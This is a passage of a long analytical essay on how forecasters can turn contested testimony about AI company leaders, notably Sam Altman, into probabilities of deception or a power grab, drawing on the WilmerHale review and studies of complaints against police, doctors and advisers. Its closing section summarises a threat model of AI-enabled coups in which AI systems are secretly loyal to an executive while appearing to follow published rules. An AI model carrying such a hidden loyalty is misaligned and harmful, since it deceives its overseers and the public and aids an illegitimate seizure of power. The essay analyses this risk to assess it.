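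Altman also influenced who would oversee the review. While negotiating his return, he texted Nadella a proposal for a board of Taylor, D'Angelo and the economist Larry Summers, in which "bret handles the investigation". Those three became the new board. OpenAI announced on 8 December 2023 that a committee of Taylor and Summers had chosen two WilmerHale lawyers, Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin, to carry out the review. Taylor and Summers may have been fair, but they had joined a company that had nearly collapsed without Altman, and a finding against him could have restarted the crisis.

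The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, according to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024. They found that a breakdown in trust had led to Altman's dismissal. In their view, the old board had acted within its discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They found that the directors had acted hastily, without conducting a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond.

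The published summary contains no finding on whether Altman lied. WilmerHale did conclude that the old board's public statement that he was "not consistently candid" accurately described the directors' reasons for dismissing him. This confirms what the directors believed, but not that they were right. A chief executive can also mislead his board quite seriously without obliging it to dismiss him.

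Part of the result favoured Altman's accusers. Taylor told reporters that the review had found the old board acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). That is evidence against the claim by Altman's adviser Chris Lehane that the dismissal was a coup by people with an ideological agenda. The evidence is stronger because Taylor was supporting Altman when he said it.

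Six people close to the inquiry told Farrow and Marantz that it seemed designed to limit transparency. Some said the investigators had at first failed to contact important people at the company. One employee complained that the investigators were interested only in the dismissal, not in "the history of his integrity". Others were reluctant to share their concerns because they doubted they would stay anonymous. Farrow and Marantz concluded that the investigators had spent much of their effort looking for clear crimes.

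WilmerHale never wrote a report. Its lawyers briefed Taylor and Summers orally, partly because the two directors' personal lawyers had advised against putting the findings in writing, according to a person close to the inquiry. Altman told the reporters he believed that every director who joined after his return had received the oral briefings. Someone with direct knowledge called that "an absolute, outright lie". A written report with a list of recipients would have prevented this dispute.

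Some of the lawyers involved said the review was independent and comprehensive and "followed the facts wherever they led". Taylor called it "thorough and independent" and said the briefings had left no need for a formal written report. The lawyers were defending their own work and Taylor was defending his own decision, while some of the critics probably wanted a different result. The two sides disagree about how broad the review was, but nobody disputes that there is no written report. According to OpenAI's summary, the review covered management problems beyond the immediate events.

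### How to score a clearance

The value of a clearance depends on how often the same inquiry would clear a deceptive leader. Suppose it would clear 90 percent of honest leaders and 60 percent of deceptive ones. An honest leader is then 1.5 times as likely to be cleared as a deceptive one. A forecaster who began with a 10 percent probability that the leader was deceptive would lower it to about 7 percent after a clearance.

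A finding against the leader would have moved the estimate further. The same inquiry would fail to clear 40 percent of deceptive leaders and 10 percent of honest ones, a ratio of 4. Such a finding would therefore raise the probability that the leader is deceptive from 10 to 31 percent. The table compares this inquiry with a narrower one and a more thorough one.

| Kind of inquiry | Honest leaders cleared | Deceptive leaders cleared | A prior of 10 percent after clearance | The same prior after an adverse finding |
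|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks mainly for crimes | 98 percent | 95 percent | 9.7 percent | 22 percent |
| The example above | 90 percent | 60 percent | 6.9 percent | 31 percent |
| Tests each disputed statement and publishes the evidence | 90 percent | 20 percent | 2.4 percent | 47 percent |

The WilmerHale review probably belongs between the first two rows as evidence on whether Altman habitually misleads colleagues. It deserves more weight on whether he broke the law, because investigators with 30,000 documents would have had a good chance of finding embezzlement, for example, and little choice but to report it.

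The missing report is also evidence, but it is easy to overrate. Companies often avoid writing down findings because an opponent in court might obtain them, and Musk had sued OpenAI the week before the review ended. Suppose a committee omits a written report half the time when it clears an honest leader and 70 percent of the time when it clears a deceptive one. If the chance of clearance is 0.9 for an honest leader and 0.6 for a deceptive one, the chance of a clearance with no report is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45 percent, for the honest leader and 0.6 × 0.7, or 42 percent, for the deceptive one. On these figures, the missing report cancels nearly all the effect of the clearance, so the forecaster should hardly change the estimate.

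### Why courts limit character evidence

American courts usually forbid lawyers from using a claim that Altman misled his colleagues in 2023 to argue that he misled Musk in 2017, although a forecaster would naturally draw that inference. Rule 404 of the Federal Rules of Evidence excludes evidence of a person's character when it is used to show that he acted in character on a particular occasion. But lawyers can sometimes use other acts to show that something was not a mistake, and Rule 608 lets them attack the truthfulness of anyone who testifies.

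In *Michelson v. United States* (1948), the Supreme Court explained that judges exclude character evidence because it "is said to weigh too much with the jury", not because it is irrelevant. Jurors might decide that a man with a bad record deserves to lose regardless of what he did this time. Lawyers would also spend days arguing about old quarrels that have little to do with the case.

A court might exclude evidence of a pattern of deception, but forecasters would be foolish to ignore it. They are trying to predict what a leader will do, and his past behaviour is one of the best guides available. They also have less reason to exclude such evidence, because nobody goes to prison or loses a company over their estimate.

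But forecasters can overrate character as easily as jurors can, and they have no judge to stop them. Someone who already thinks Altman is a liar may interpret the confusion over GPT-4 Turbo as a lie and then cite it as further proof of his character, which counts his reputation twice. A forecaster can avoid this by settling on a likelihood ratio for each episode before deciding what kind of leader Altman is.

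Courts also set a standard of proof. A civil plaintiff usually has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, while a prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, because a wrongful conviction is much worse than a wrong result in most civil cases. These thresholds turn a probability into a yes or a no. A civil claim with a 45 percent chance of being true loses, as does one with a 5 percent chance. A forecaster needs to distinguish the two, since a 45 percent chance that the head of an AI company deceives his board would justify much closer supervision. A plaintiff can also win when jurors think the claim is only slightly more likely true than not, so a verdict against a leader doesn't prove the claim.

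Courts also let the accused answer before they decide. WilmerHale found that OpenAI's old board had not given Altman that chance. A forecaster should look for the leader's reply to each accusation before assigning the accusation a likelihood ratio. Altman's replies vary a good deal in quality. He has given a specific alternative account of the coup accusation against the Amodeis, but says only that he doesn't remember denying that the Microsoft provision existed.

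## How well do contested complaints predict later misconduct?

Altman disputes much of what his former colleagues say about him, and no court has decided who is right. The complaints could still help a forecaster if people who attract many of them tend to behave badly later, even when nobody settles the complaints themselves. Nobody seems to have tested this on the heads of AI companies, but researchers have tested it on police officers, doctors and financial advisers.

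### A few complaints and a great many

The most useful study of unproven complaints is *Good Cop, Bad Cop* (Rozema and Schanzenbach, 2018), which used more than 50,000 civilian complaints made against Chicago police between 2002 and 2014. Most were about arrests, searches and verbal abuse. Investigators sustained only 2.4 percent of all the complaints.

Average complaints per officer ranged from 0.17 a year in the quietest district to 0.62 in the worst, so a simple count would be unfair to some officers. Rozema and Schanzenbach therefore compared each officer with others in the same district in the same half-year, and adjusted for age and length of service. Part of each officer's remaining difference was luck, so they also multiplied it by the estimated share of the variation that comes from lasting differences between officers, which was only about a fifth.

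They then used complaints up to mid-2008 to predict civil rights lawsuits from 2009 to 2014. These lawsuits are a reasonable sign of serious misconduct, because lawyers who are paid from the damages avoid weak cases and officers have considerable legal immunity.

Among the 80 percent of officers with the lowest adjusted scores, complaints had no relation to later lawsuits. Risk rose sharply near the top of the range. The 1 percent with the highest scores had almost five times as many payouts as the average officer and over four times the total damages.

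Rozema and Schanzenbach checked their adjustment for differences between districts by following officers who changed districts. On average, the complaints these officers drew in the new district matched the predictions from their earlier records almost one for one, so the predictions didn't just reflect where an officer worked.

Police unions and some criminologists have argued that busy officers simply attract more complaints. To test this, Rozema and Schanzenbach looked at complaints that don't arise from dealing with the public on duty. The worst 1 percent of officers had about twice the average number of complaints from supervisors and fellow officers. They also had about four times the average for off-duty conduct such as drunk driving, a difference that busier patrols don't explain.

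These results suggest that an extreme complaint record multiplied the odds of a payout by roughly 4 to 10, while having a few complaints rather than none hardly changed them. About 11 percent of officers had at least one payout. If the worst 1 percent were five times as likely to have one, 55 percent of them did, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 10. But the fivefold difference is in the number of payouts, and some officers had several. If officers in the worst group who had any payouts averaged two each, only about 35 percent of the group had at least one, and the ratio falls to about 4.

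Even an extreme record predicts only a small part of the misconduct. Rozema and Schanzenbach estimated that replacing the worst 120 officers with average ones would have saved Chicago just over $6 million over six years. The city was paying out nearly $50 million a year, so the saving is about 2 percent of the six-year total.

Jason Van Dyke, the officer who shot 17-year-old Laquan McDonald in 2014, was in the worst 3 percent of officers before the shooting, along with roughly 360 others. Killings like that one are so rare that almost none of the others will ever commit one. "Maybe if Van Dyke had been flagged and had a partner that night," Schanzenbach said in the American Economic Association's *Good cop, bad cop* (2019), it would have turned out differently. A record like Van Dyke's is a good reason to supervise an officer, even though it doesn't make that officer likely to kill someone.

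Complaints about doctors are similarly concentrated. *Physician Specialty Differences in Unprofessional Behaviors Observed and Reported by Coworkers* (Cooper, Hickson and colleagues, 2024) covers 35,120 American physicians from 2018 to 2022. Coworkers reported 9.1 percent of them at least once, and 1.0 percent had a pattern of repeated reports, based on a formula that gave more weight to recent and severe ones. Only 1.4 percent drew a report about integrity, such as billing for a much longer visit than the patient received.

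This study didn't measure what the doctors did later, so it gives no likelihood ratio. It does suggest that most professionals never draw a formal complaint from a colleague. That is weaker evidence against Altman than it might seem, because magazines don't interview a hundred of a surgeon's colleagues to find complaints. Rates also varied by type of work, with coworkers reporting 13.8 percent of surgeons but only 5.6 percent of doctors who neither operate nor carry out procedures.

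### Proof, oaths and payment

In Chicago, the full set of complaints identified the riskiest police officers, even though investigators upheld few of those complaints. Counting only the upheld ones would have meant discarding almost all the evidence.

About 55 percent of the complaints lapsed because the complainant didn't swear an affidavit, which came with a warning about perjury. Rozema and Schanzenbach found that sworn and unsworn complaints predicted lawsuits about equally well. The unsworn ones did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. They had only a few years of data for this test, so they could have missed a modest advantage for sworn complaints. Still, the result fits experiments in which oaths reduced lying only a little. An accusation against a leader shouldn't lose much weight just because the speaker made it in a memo or an interview rather than under oath.

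The effect of anonymity is harder to assess. An affidavit requires a name, so any anonymous complaints in Chicago must have been unsworn. But the unsworn complaints also included some from people who gave their names and then stopped cooperating, so comparing sworn and unsworn complaints doesn't isolate the effect of anonymity.

The rates at which companies' investigators confirm named and anonymous reports are a poor guide to which kind is more often true. Suppose 60 percent of both kinds are true. Investigators can go back to a named employee with questions, so they confirm 70 percent of the true named reports and only 45 percent of the true anonymous ones. They will then confirm 42 percent of all named reports and 27 percent of all anonymous ones, though both kinds are equally likely to be true. Calculating a likelihood ratio would require knowing how often employees make each kind of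 report about innocent people, which confirmation rates don't show.

Paid whistleblowers are the clearest case of interested witnesses, and paying them seems to do less harm than one might expect. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf and keep 15 to 30 percent of what it recovers. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) covers more than 5,000 of these lawsuits. Three appeals-court decisions had raised likely rewards in some parts of the country but not others, which allowed a comparison between them.

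Higher rewards brought 6.9 percent more lawsuits. The Justice Department spent 36.5 percent longer investigating the average case, and the share of cases it joined and the share that settled each rose by about 3 percent. These results suggest that the extra lawsuits were not all worthless, contrary to what critics of such programmes would expect. In an earlier draft by Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019), 30 percent of the lawsuits settled. That share should have fallen to about 28 percent if every additional lawsuit had been worthless.

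These data can't be used to calculate a likelihood ratio either, because nobody knows which accusations were true. Case outcomes are an unreliable guide, since companies sometimes settle false claims and defeat true ones.

These findings seem to conflict with the earlier model, in which a rival's motive makes the accusation nearly worthless. But a whistleblower gets the reward only if the government recovers money, and often suffers for reporting, so someone with no evidence has little reason to come forward. In more than a third of the cases, whistleblowers said their employer had fired them. Their incomes were later about $6,500 a year lower than those of similar colleagues.

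A competitor, by contrast, benefits as soon as customers or recruits believe an accusation, even if nobody proves it. Musk had both kinds of interest, since bad publicity for OpenAI could help xAI even if he lost in court. The whistleblower study is therefore a reason to discount paid accusers less, but that reason doesn't extend to rivals.

### From one kind of misconduct to another

Earlier misconduct predicts later misconduct most strongly among financial advisers, where the two were of the same kind. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) examined the records of about 1.2 million American advisers from 2005 to 2015. It counted only cases that went against the adviser, such as a settlement with a customer, a regulator's final decision or the loss of a job after allegations, and excluded complaints that were pending, withdrawn or rejected.

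In any one year, 0.6 percent of advisers had a new case of misconduct. Advisers with an earlier case were about five times as likely as the average adviser to have another. Of those with a record, 27 percent had more than one case. Egan and colleagues checked whether bad luck could explain this. They could follow the advisers for 3.6 years on average after the first case, so if misconduct struck at random, the share with a second case would be:

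1 − (1 − 0.006)³·⁶ ≈ 2 percent

The risk fell with time. Among advisers with a case of misconduct, 11 percent had another one a year later, about 4 percent in the fifth year and 1.5 percent in the ninth. Compared with the usual rate of 0.6 percent, those figures imply likelihood ratios of about 20, 7 and 2.5. The first ratio is probably too high, because customers can file complaints about the same episode in different years.

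Even with the ratio of 20, the chance of no new case in the following year is 89 percent. The ratio also applies to misconduct that had been established or settled for money, so it fits disputed accusations poorly. Egan and colleagues found that advisers with a pending dispute were more likely to have committed misconduct than advisers with no disputes, but gave no figure.

The same records show that keeping a job is only weak evidence of innocence. Of the advisers with a new case of misconduct, 52 percent were still at the same firm a year later, compared with 81 percent of the others, so staying has a likelihood ratio of about 0.64 for misconduct. Altman's return to OpenAI should be treated as even weaker evidence of innocence, because staff and investors pressed for it without knowing whether he had misled the board.

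Complaints predict much less when the later outcome is of a different kind. Cooper, Spain and colleagues' *Association of Coworker Reports About Unprofessional Behavior by Surgeons With Surgical Complications* tested whether coworkers' complaints about surgeons at two American academic medical centres predicted complications in the surgeons' patients within 30 days. The complaints covered disrespect, unsafe care, dishonesty and neglect of duties. The researchers suspected that if a surgeon had shouted at a doctor from another department, that doctor might hesitate to speak up the next time a patient got worse.

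The study covered 202 surgeons and 13,653 patients. Among patients whose surgeon had no reports in the previous three years, 10.7 percent had complications. Among those whose surgeon had four or more, 14.1 percent did, a rate 32 percent higher. But surgeons with more reports also had sicker patients and longer operations. After adjusting for such differences, the rate was only 11.9 percent higher.

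Surgeons with one to three reports had a slightly larger adjusted excess, 14.3 percent, so risk didn't rise with the number of reports. The overall result was borderline statistically significant (p = 0.05), and the study found no significant difference in deaths.

Of the patients who had complications, 18.6 percent had a surgeon with four or more reports, compared with 14.9 percent of the other patients. The likelihood ratio is 1.25 before the adjustments and about 1.1 after them. A forecaster who started at 10 percent would move to 12 percent at most.

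*Co-worker unprofessional behaviour and patient safety risks* (McMullan, Churruca and colleagues, 2024), an Australian study, analysed 1,310 reports from eight hospitals. The people who made the reports thought that patients had been at risk in 30.2 percent of cases. Reports that somebody had withheld information had 2.5 times the odds of mentioning such a risk, while reports of rude speech had lower odds than the rest. The same person described the behaviour and judged the danger, and nobody checked what happened to the patients. The study therefore shows what hospital staff worry about, but it gives no likelihood ratio for actual harm that would justify giving more weight to complaints about candour.

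Another way to test whether dishonesty carries over is to compare people's private and professional conduct. In *Personal infidelity and professional conduct in 4 settings*, Griffin, Kruger and Maturana (2019) used customer data that hackers had stolen from Ashley Madison, a dating website for married people. They compared professionals accused or found guilty of misconduct with similar people who had clean or nearly clean records.

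Among 960 Chicago police officers with bad complaint records, 2.9 percent had paid to use the site, compared with 1.3 percent of matched officers. For financial advisers, the figures were 3.3 and 1.4 percent. Among people the Securities and Exchange Commission had sued over white-collar offences, 4.0 percent had used it, compared with 1.8 percent of comparable chief executives and finance chiefs. Dividing the first figure in each pair by the second gives likelihood ratios between 2.2 and 2.4. The police ratio is probably a little too high for ordinary use, because the matched officers had at most one complaint each, a better record than average.

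Griffin and colleagues also found that large public companies were more than twice as likely to have engaged in corporate misconduct if their chief executive or finance chief had used the site. Of the people in these studies, these executives are the most similar to the heads of AI companies, but the finding is based on 47 chief executives and 48 finance chiefs who had paid accounts. The measure of misconduct also includes being the target of a shareholder lawsuit.

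| Evidence | Outcome | Approximate likelihood ratio | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint record in the worst 1 percent of Chicago police (Rozema and Schanzenbach) | A payout in a civil rights lawsuit | 4 to 10 | The fivefold difference is in payouts, not in officers who had one |
| A few complaints instead of none, same officers | The same | About 1 | Lawsuits miss less serious misconduct |
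| An adviser's misconduct one, five and nine years earlier (Egan and colleagues) | New misconduct that year | 20, 7 and 2.5 | Covers only cases that went against the adviser |
| Paid use of an infidelity website (Griffin and colleagues) | Professional misconduct | 2.2 to 2.4 | Few people used it, and some of the misconduct was only alleged |
| Four or more coworker reports about a surgeon (Cooper and colleagues) | Complications in a patient | 1.25, or about 1.1 after adjustment | Two hospitals, and a result at the edge of significance |

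The ratios are highest where the evidence and the outcome are most alike. If the same holds for AI leaders, complaints that Altman misled colleagues should be better evidence that he will mislead colleagues than that he will break the law. Similarity may not explain all of the difference in the ratios, though, because the advisers' earlier misconduct was also the best established.

### Why AI leaders are a poor fit

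The Chicago method depends on having about 12,000 people who do similar work. Perhaps a dozen people run leading AI companies, which is too few to identify a worst 1 percent. A forecaster could compare Altman with the heads of other large companies, but nobody has collected comparable testimony from their directors and colleagues. Without it, we can't tell whether his record resembles those of the worst Chicago officers or those of the 80 percent for whom complaints meant nothing. Counting his accusers wouldn't tell us either, for the reasons given earlier.

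This uncertainty should lower the likelihood ratio. Suppose an extreme record has a ratio of 7 and an ordinary one has a ratio of 1, and the forecaster thinks Altman's record is equally likely to be extreme or ordinary. A prior of 10 percent would rise to 44 percent if the record is extreme and stay at 10 percent if it is ordinary. The average is 27 percent, which corresponds to a ratio of a little over 3.

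Chief executives of companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars also attract lawsuits because of their position, much as police captains do. Rozema and Schanzenbach left captains and other senior officers out of their study because plaintiffs routinely name them, which makes a lawsuit against one weak evidence of his conduct.

Public complaints can also seem more predictive than they are because they can lead to lawsuits. Chicago kept its complaint files from the public until 2015, so lawyers couldn't use them to decide whom to sue. But anyone can read the complaints about Altman, and Musk has used the board's dismissal of Altman to support his own case. Suppose complaints had no connection with a leader's conduct, but public complaints raised the chance of a lawsuit within five years from 20 to 50 percent. The odds of a lawsuit would rise fourfold, and a researcher who treated lawsuits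 as misconduct would wrongly conclude that complaints were strong evidence of it.

For the same reason, a new lawsuit or another critical article about Altman would do little to confirm the old accusations. A better test would be evidence his accusers can't produce themselves, such as a regulator's comparison of OpenAI's published safety reports with its internal results. Such tests are rare and slow, so forecasters may wait years to learn whether the complaints predicted later misconduct.

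The people who complained about Chicago officers were mostly strangers to one another who had met the officer on different days. Altman's main accusers had worked together, and several had compared notes. The hospital reports are more like the accusations against Altman, since coworkers talk to each other and one person can file several reports. Such reports predicted very little in the surgeons' study, though this may be more because the outcome measured was far removed from the reported behavior than because coworkers shared gossip.

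Musk's record fits the study of financial advisers better than Altman's does. Egan and colleagues would probably count his 2018 settlement with the Securities and Exchange Commission over a misleading tweet as misconduct. Four years later he posted the tweets about Twitter that a jury has since found misleading. That looks like the advisers' pattern of repeating similar offences, though he is appealing the verdict, and far more investors watch his words than any financial adviser's. His record is a good reason to expect him to make more misleading statements to investors.

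Altman has no comparable ruling or settlement on his record. Egan and colleagues also counted job losses that followed allegations, and his dismissal in November 2023 looks a little like one. But OpenAI took him back within five days, and its investigators published no finding on whether he had lied.

Anthropic's leaders have drawn few public accusations of dishonesty from people who worked with them. In Chicago, police officers with a few complaints were no riskier than those with none. An isolated accusation against Dario Amodei should therefore hardly raise a forecaster's risk estimate, and for the same reason the lack of more accusations is only mildly reassuring.

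None of these studies measured anything like a power grab. Police payouts, customer settlements and surgical complications are all common enough to count, and the people responsible rarely needed accomplices. A forecaster therefore has to use judgement to choose a likelihood ratio for complaints about candour as evidence of a future power grab. The surgeons' study is a reason not to choose a high one, because even four or more complaints barely predicted harm to the surgeon's own patients.

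## How can the record become a probability of misconduct or a power grab?

No study has followed leaders who mislead their colleagues to see how many later try to seize power, so a forecaster has to estimate the probability in steps. The first step is to estimate how likely it is that a leader has the trait his critics describe, and the second is to estimate how likely someone with that trait is to do something worse. The example here concerns a hypothetical head of an AI company whose record looks roughly like Altman's, and all its numbers are illustrative.

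### From the testimony to the trait

The claim is that the leader habitually deceives colleagues. The forecaster starts with a prior of 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4, and sorts the evidence into four groups. He gives each group one likelihood ratio, however many people and articles it contains, so that he doesn't treat accounts with a common source as independent evidence. He also sets each ratio given the groups he has already counted. For example, an earlier colleague's complaint counts only for what it adds to the directors' complaints.

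| Group of evidence | Sceptical ratio | Middle ratio | Credulous ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals and opposing litigants | 1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Recent directors and executives, with their documents | 2 | 5 | 12 |
| Earlier colleagues | 1.2 | 2 | 4 |
| Supporters, and an inquiry that left him in his job | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| All four multiplied together | 1.2 | 6.6 | 57.6 |
| A prior of 20 percent becomes | 23 percent | 62 percent | 94 percent |

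In the middle column, multiplying odds of 1 to 4 by 6.6 gives 1.65 to 1, which is 62 percent.

Two people can read the same record and reach very different views without either being absurd. The sceptic thinks that rivals would have attacked anybody in the leader's position. He sees the directors and executives as one faction that mostly repeated one colleague's stories, and he is impressed that so many staff wanted the leader back. The credulous reader thinks that several insiders saw the deception first-hand, that their messages from the time confirm it, and that earlier colleagues independently had the same experience. He regards the inquiry as a formality.

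The forecaster can see where the disagreement comes from by changing one group's value at a time and leaving the others at their middle values. Raising the value for the directors and executives from 2 to 12 raises the result from 40 to 80 percent. The result ranges from 50 to 77 percent for the earlier colleagues, 58 to 69 for the supporters and the inquiry, and 60 to 69 for the rivals. Time spent reading the depositions of former executives is therefore more useful than time spent reading Musk's posts.

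The prior affects the result about as much as the directors' evidence does. With the middle likelihood ratios, a prior of 5 percent becomes 26 percent, 10 percent becomes 42 percent, and 40 percent becomes 81 percent. Nobody has counted how many chief executives habitually deceive their colleagues, so people will start with different priors. D'Agostini writes that people can do without priors only if they avoid probabilistic inference.

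### Letters and numbers instead of ratios

Intelligence services have the same problem with informants, and many of them grade reports in words. Under the Admiralty Code, which defence organisations have used since the 1940s, an officer grades the source from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable) and, separately, the information from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable). F means the officer can't judge the source, and 6 means the same for the information. A doubtful story from a trusted source would be A4, and the rumour about Altman that reporters couldn't confirm after months of trying might be E5.

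Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, asked 37 US Army captains who were finishing a course for intelligence officers how likely reports with these grades were to be true. When the captains knew only that the source was "fairly reliable", their answers averaged 57 percent but ranged from 40 to 80 percent. For a source that was "not usually reliable", the answers ranged from 15 to 70 percent.

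The captains did agree about which reports were better. When Samet compared how they ranked 25 combinations of the two grades, the average correlation between pairs of captains was 0.89. So the captains could tell from the words which of two reports to prefer, but not how far either report should change their minds. Two people who both call McCauley "usually reliable" could still disagree a good deal about Altman without noticing.

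Most captains also linked the two grades, though the army manual told them to keep the grades separate. Of the 37 captains, 27 expected a source graded C to supply information graded 3, and so on along the scale. Officers in the field seem to have done the same. Samet cites a 1968 study of an army exercise in which 87 percent of graded reports had matching grades such as A1, B2 or C3, and 74 percent had a B2.

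Samet showed the captains pairs of reports predicting attacks on different camps. In each pair, one report had the higher grade for its source and the other had the higher grade for its content. The captains chose the report with the higher content grade 72 percent of the time, and 78 percent when he repeated the test two weeks later.

More recent results are less one-sided. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) tested the same code on 74 intelligence analysts and 175 non-analysts. Both groups gave source and content similar weight when they judged how informative an item was or how likely they would be to use it, but they usually gave more weight to the source when they judged how trustworthy the information was. This is a reason to be careful with the word "trust", because someone who asks whether they trust the testimony about Altman may end up judging Toner or Musk instead of what they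 said.

The code has two deeper weaknesses for a forecaster. The first is that a grade for information already includes the officer's prior, because he is supposed to judge the report against everything else he knows. Suppose he concludes that a report is 57 percent likely to be true. If he thought the claim 20 percent likely beforehand, the report had a likelihood ratio of about 5. If he began at 50 percent, the ratio was only 1.3. A colleague who sees just the grade doesn't know the officer's prior, so he can't combine the grade properly with the next report.

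The other weakness is in the top grade, "confirmed by other sources". Murati's story about the safety review appears in both her testimony and Sutskever's memo, and a careless officer might count that as confirmation. Samet raised a similar worry about a few sources who confirm one another on something highly improbable.

He suggested replacing both grades with a single number for the probability that a report is true, and 21 of his 37 captains favoured a single scale of some kind. A likelihood ratio is better for combining evidence because it leaves the prior out. But the code judges the source and the story separately, and a forecaster should keep that separation by writing a sentence on each beside every ratio. Otherwise, a ratio of 1 for a rival's claim could mean either that the rival would make it whether or not it was true, or that the forecaster has no idea how to weigh it.

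### From the trait to a power grab

Most people who deceive their colleagues never try to seize control of anything. To get from one to the other, the forecaster needs two more numbers: the probability that a habitual deceiver in this job would attempt a power grab over, say, ten years, and the same probability for everyone else. If these are 3 percent and 1 percent, and p is the probability that the leader is a habitual deceiver, then:

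probability of an attempt = 0.03 × p + 0.01 × (1 − p) = 0.01 + 0.02 × p

A forecaster who sees a closer link between deceit and power-seeking might use 10 percent for deceivers and keep 1 percent for others.

| | Before the testimony | Sceptical | Middle | Credulous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He habitually deceives colleagues | 20 percent | 23 percent | 62 percent | 94 percent |
| He attempts a power grab (3 percent of deceivers, 1 percent of others) | 1.4 percent | 1.5 percent | 2.2 percent | 2.9 percent |
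| He attempts a power grab (10 percent of deceivers, 1 percent of others) | 2.8 percent | 3.1 percent | 6.6 percent | 9.4 percent |

On the middle reading, the probability of habitual deceit roughly triples, from 20 to 62 percent. The probability of an attempted power grab increases by a factor of only 1.6 with the weaker link and 2.4 with the stronger one.

If the testimony bears on a power grab only through the trait, it cannot raise the probability of an attempt by a larger factor than it raises the probability of the trait. In the formula, 0.01 is the risk that any leader in this job would pose, honest or not, and testimony about lying doesn't change it. Only the 0.02 × p term grows, in proportion to p. If p triples, the total therefore rises by less than a factor of three. The two probabilities would rise by the same factor only if honest leaders never attempted a power grab.

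This limits how much character testimony can raise the estimated risk of a power grab. If the prior probability that the leader habitually deceives people is 20 percent, proof that they do would raise it fivefold, to 100 percent, so it could raise the estimated risk at most fivefold. With the two sets of numbers in the table, the limit is lower, at 2.1 and 3.6 times.

The ceiling on testimony about deceit does not apply to direct evidence that a leader is seeking power. If a credible engineer testified that the leader had asked for sole, unlogged access to the company's strongest model, that would bear on the risk of a power grab whether or not he lies to colleagues. With a likelihood ratio of 5, it would raise the middle estimate from 2.2 percent to about 10 percent, more than all four groups of testimony about deceit could with either link. Musk's 2017 request for control of OpenAI is weak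 direct evidence, because he asked openly and left when the others refused. Toner's complaint that Altman resisted oversight is also partly direct evidence.

The choice between 3 and 10 percent also changes the risk estimate more than the choice of witnesses does. Switching from the weaker link to the stronger one triples the risk on the middle reading, while moving from the sceptical to the credulous reading doubles it with the weaker link.

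### Does deceit go with power-seeking?

Althaus and Baumann (2020) argue for a strong link in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*. They start from four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad: Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. They define Machiavellianism as deceiving people for one's own ends, combined with indifference to morality and an obsession with power or wealth. The four traits tend to occur together, and people who have them to a high degree may be over-represented among business and political leaders, perhaps because they want power more and have fewer scruples about how they get it. Hitler, Stalin and Mao all seem to have had such personalities.

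If that is right, a leader's lies to his colleagues could be the visible part of much worse misconduct. The same traits also go with risk-taking and willingness to make threats, so such a leader might ignore warnings that would stop others.

Althaus and Baumann point out that historians may notice signs of malevolence more readily in leaders who did great harm than in leaders who did good. Political instability or extreme ideology might also explain atrocities better than personality does. They call the evidence connecting malevolent leaders to broader dangers, such as great-power war and totalitarian rule, "fairly weak".

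Their argument also concerns a much rarer kind of person than the one in the forecast. They reserve "malevolent" for people who have at least some of these traits to a very high degree, and say that slight Machiavellian tendencies are common. Suppose that a malevolent leader had a 30 percent chance of attempting a power grab and any other leader had a 1 percent chance. For the average chance among habitual deceivers to be 3 percent, about 7 percent of them would have to be malevolent. For it to be 10 percent, about 31 percent would have to be.

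The lower figure fits the testimony about Altman better. Murati called her complaints completely management related, and other colleagues describe a man who avoids conflict and believes his own sales pitches. Those are faults in somebody who runs an AI company, but they are very different from cruelty or contempt for other people. Using 10 percent would require testimony about worse conduct, such as Altman taking revenge on people who could no longer threaten him.

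Former colleagues may be poor sources of that testimony. Althaus and Baumann think that the most dangerous people have the self-control and charm to hide what they are, and can fool friends or pay them to lie. Colleagues' reports are harder to manipulate than a questionnaire the leader fills in, but they will still miss some dangerous people. This matters more when interpreting a clean record than a bad one. If the worst leaders charm their colleagues, the shortage of complaints against Anthropic's leaders is a little less reassuring about power grabs than about everyday honesty. It would still be wrong to treat a good reputation as suspicious, because most people with good reputations have earned them.

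### Opportunity and oversight

In their report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar emphasise opportunity. Davidson explained their reasoning in an interview with Filan (2025), *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. In the past, anyone who wanted to take over a state needed many soldiers to obey and many officials to keep working, and enough of them could usually refuse. If AI systems replace those people and follow one person's instructions, that person no longer needs their consent.

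To seize power, the head of an AI company would use an AI that is secretly loyal to him while appearing to follow its published rules. Davidson thinks a coup could succeed if a tenth of the military's systems secretly obeyed the plotters and the rest did nothing during the crisis. Coups already work this way, because soldiers who believe that everyone else has accepted the new regime tend to accept it too.

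Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10 percent, a number he called "very made up". He thinks several of the conditions for one are fairly likely. In his view, a few companies will probably build AI far more capable than people, their chief executives face few effective checks, and those executives will probably want somewhat more power than they have. As an example, he cited Musk altering the instructions of his company's chatbot, Grok, to promote political views Musk likes.

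He was more doubtful about other steps. An executive might be unwilling to go as far as a secret loyalty, or governments might have checks in place by then. It might also be technically very hard to get the loyalty into hundreds of separate military systems, some of which other contractors build and inspect. He suggested giving two uncertain steps 40 percent each, which multiplies to 16 percent, and treated that as close enough to 10 percent. Then he wondered whether the answer should be higher, since either a company or a head of state could attempt a coup.

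In this argument, wanting more power is ordinary. If nearly every head of an AI company wants it, testimony that one of them is slippery does little to identify the dangerous one, and the forecaster should look mainly at what each of them could get away with. Character still matters when an executive has to decide whether to do something outrageous.

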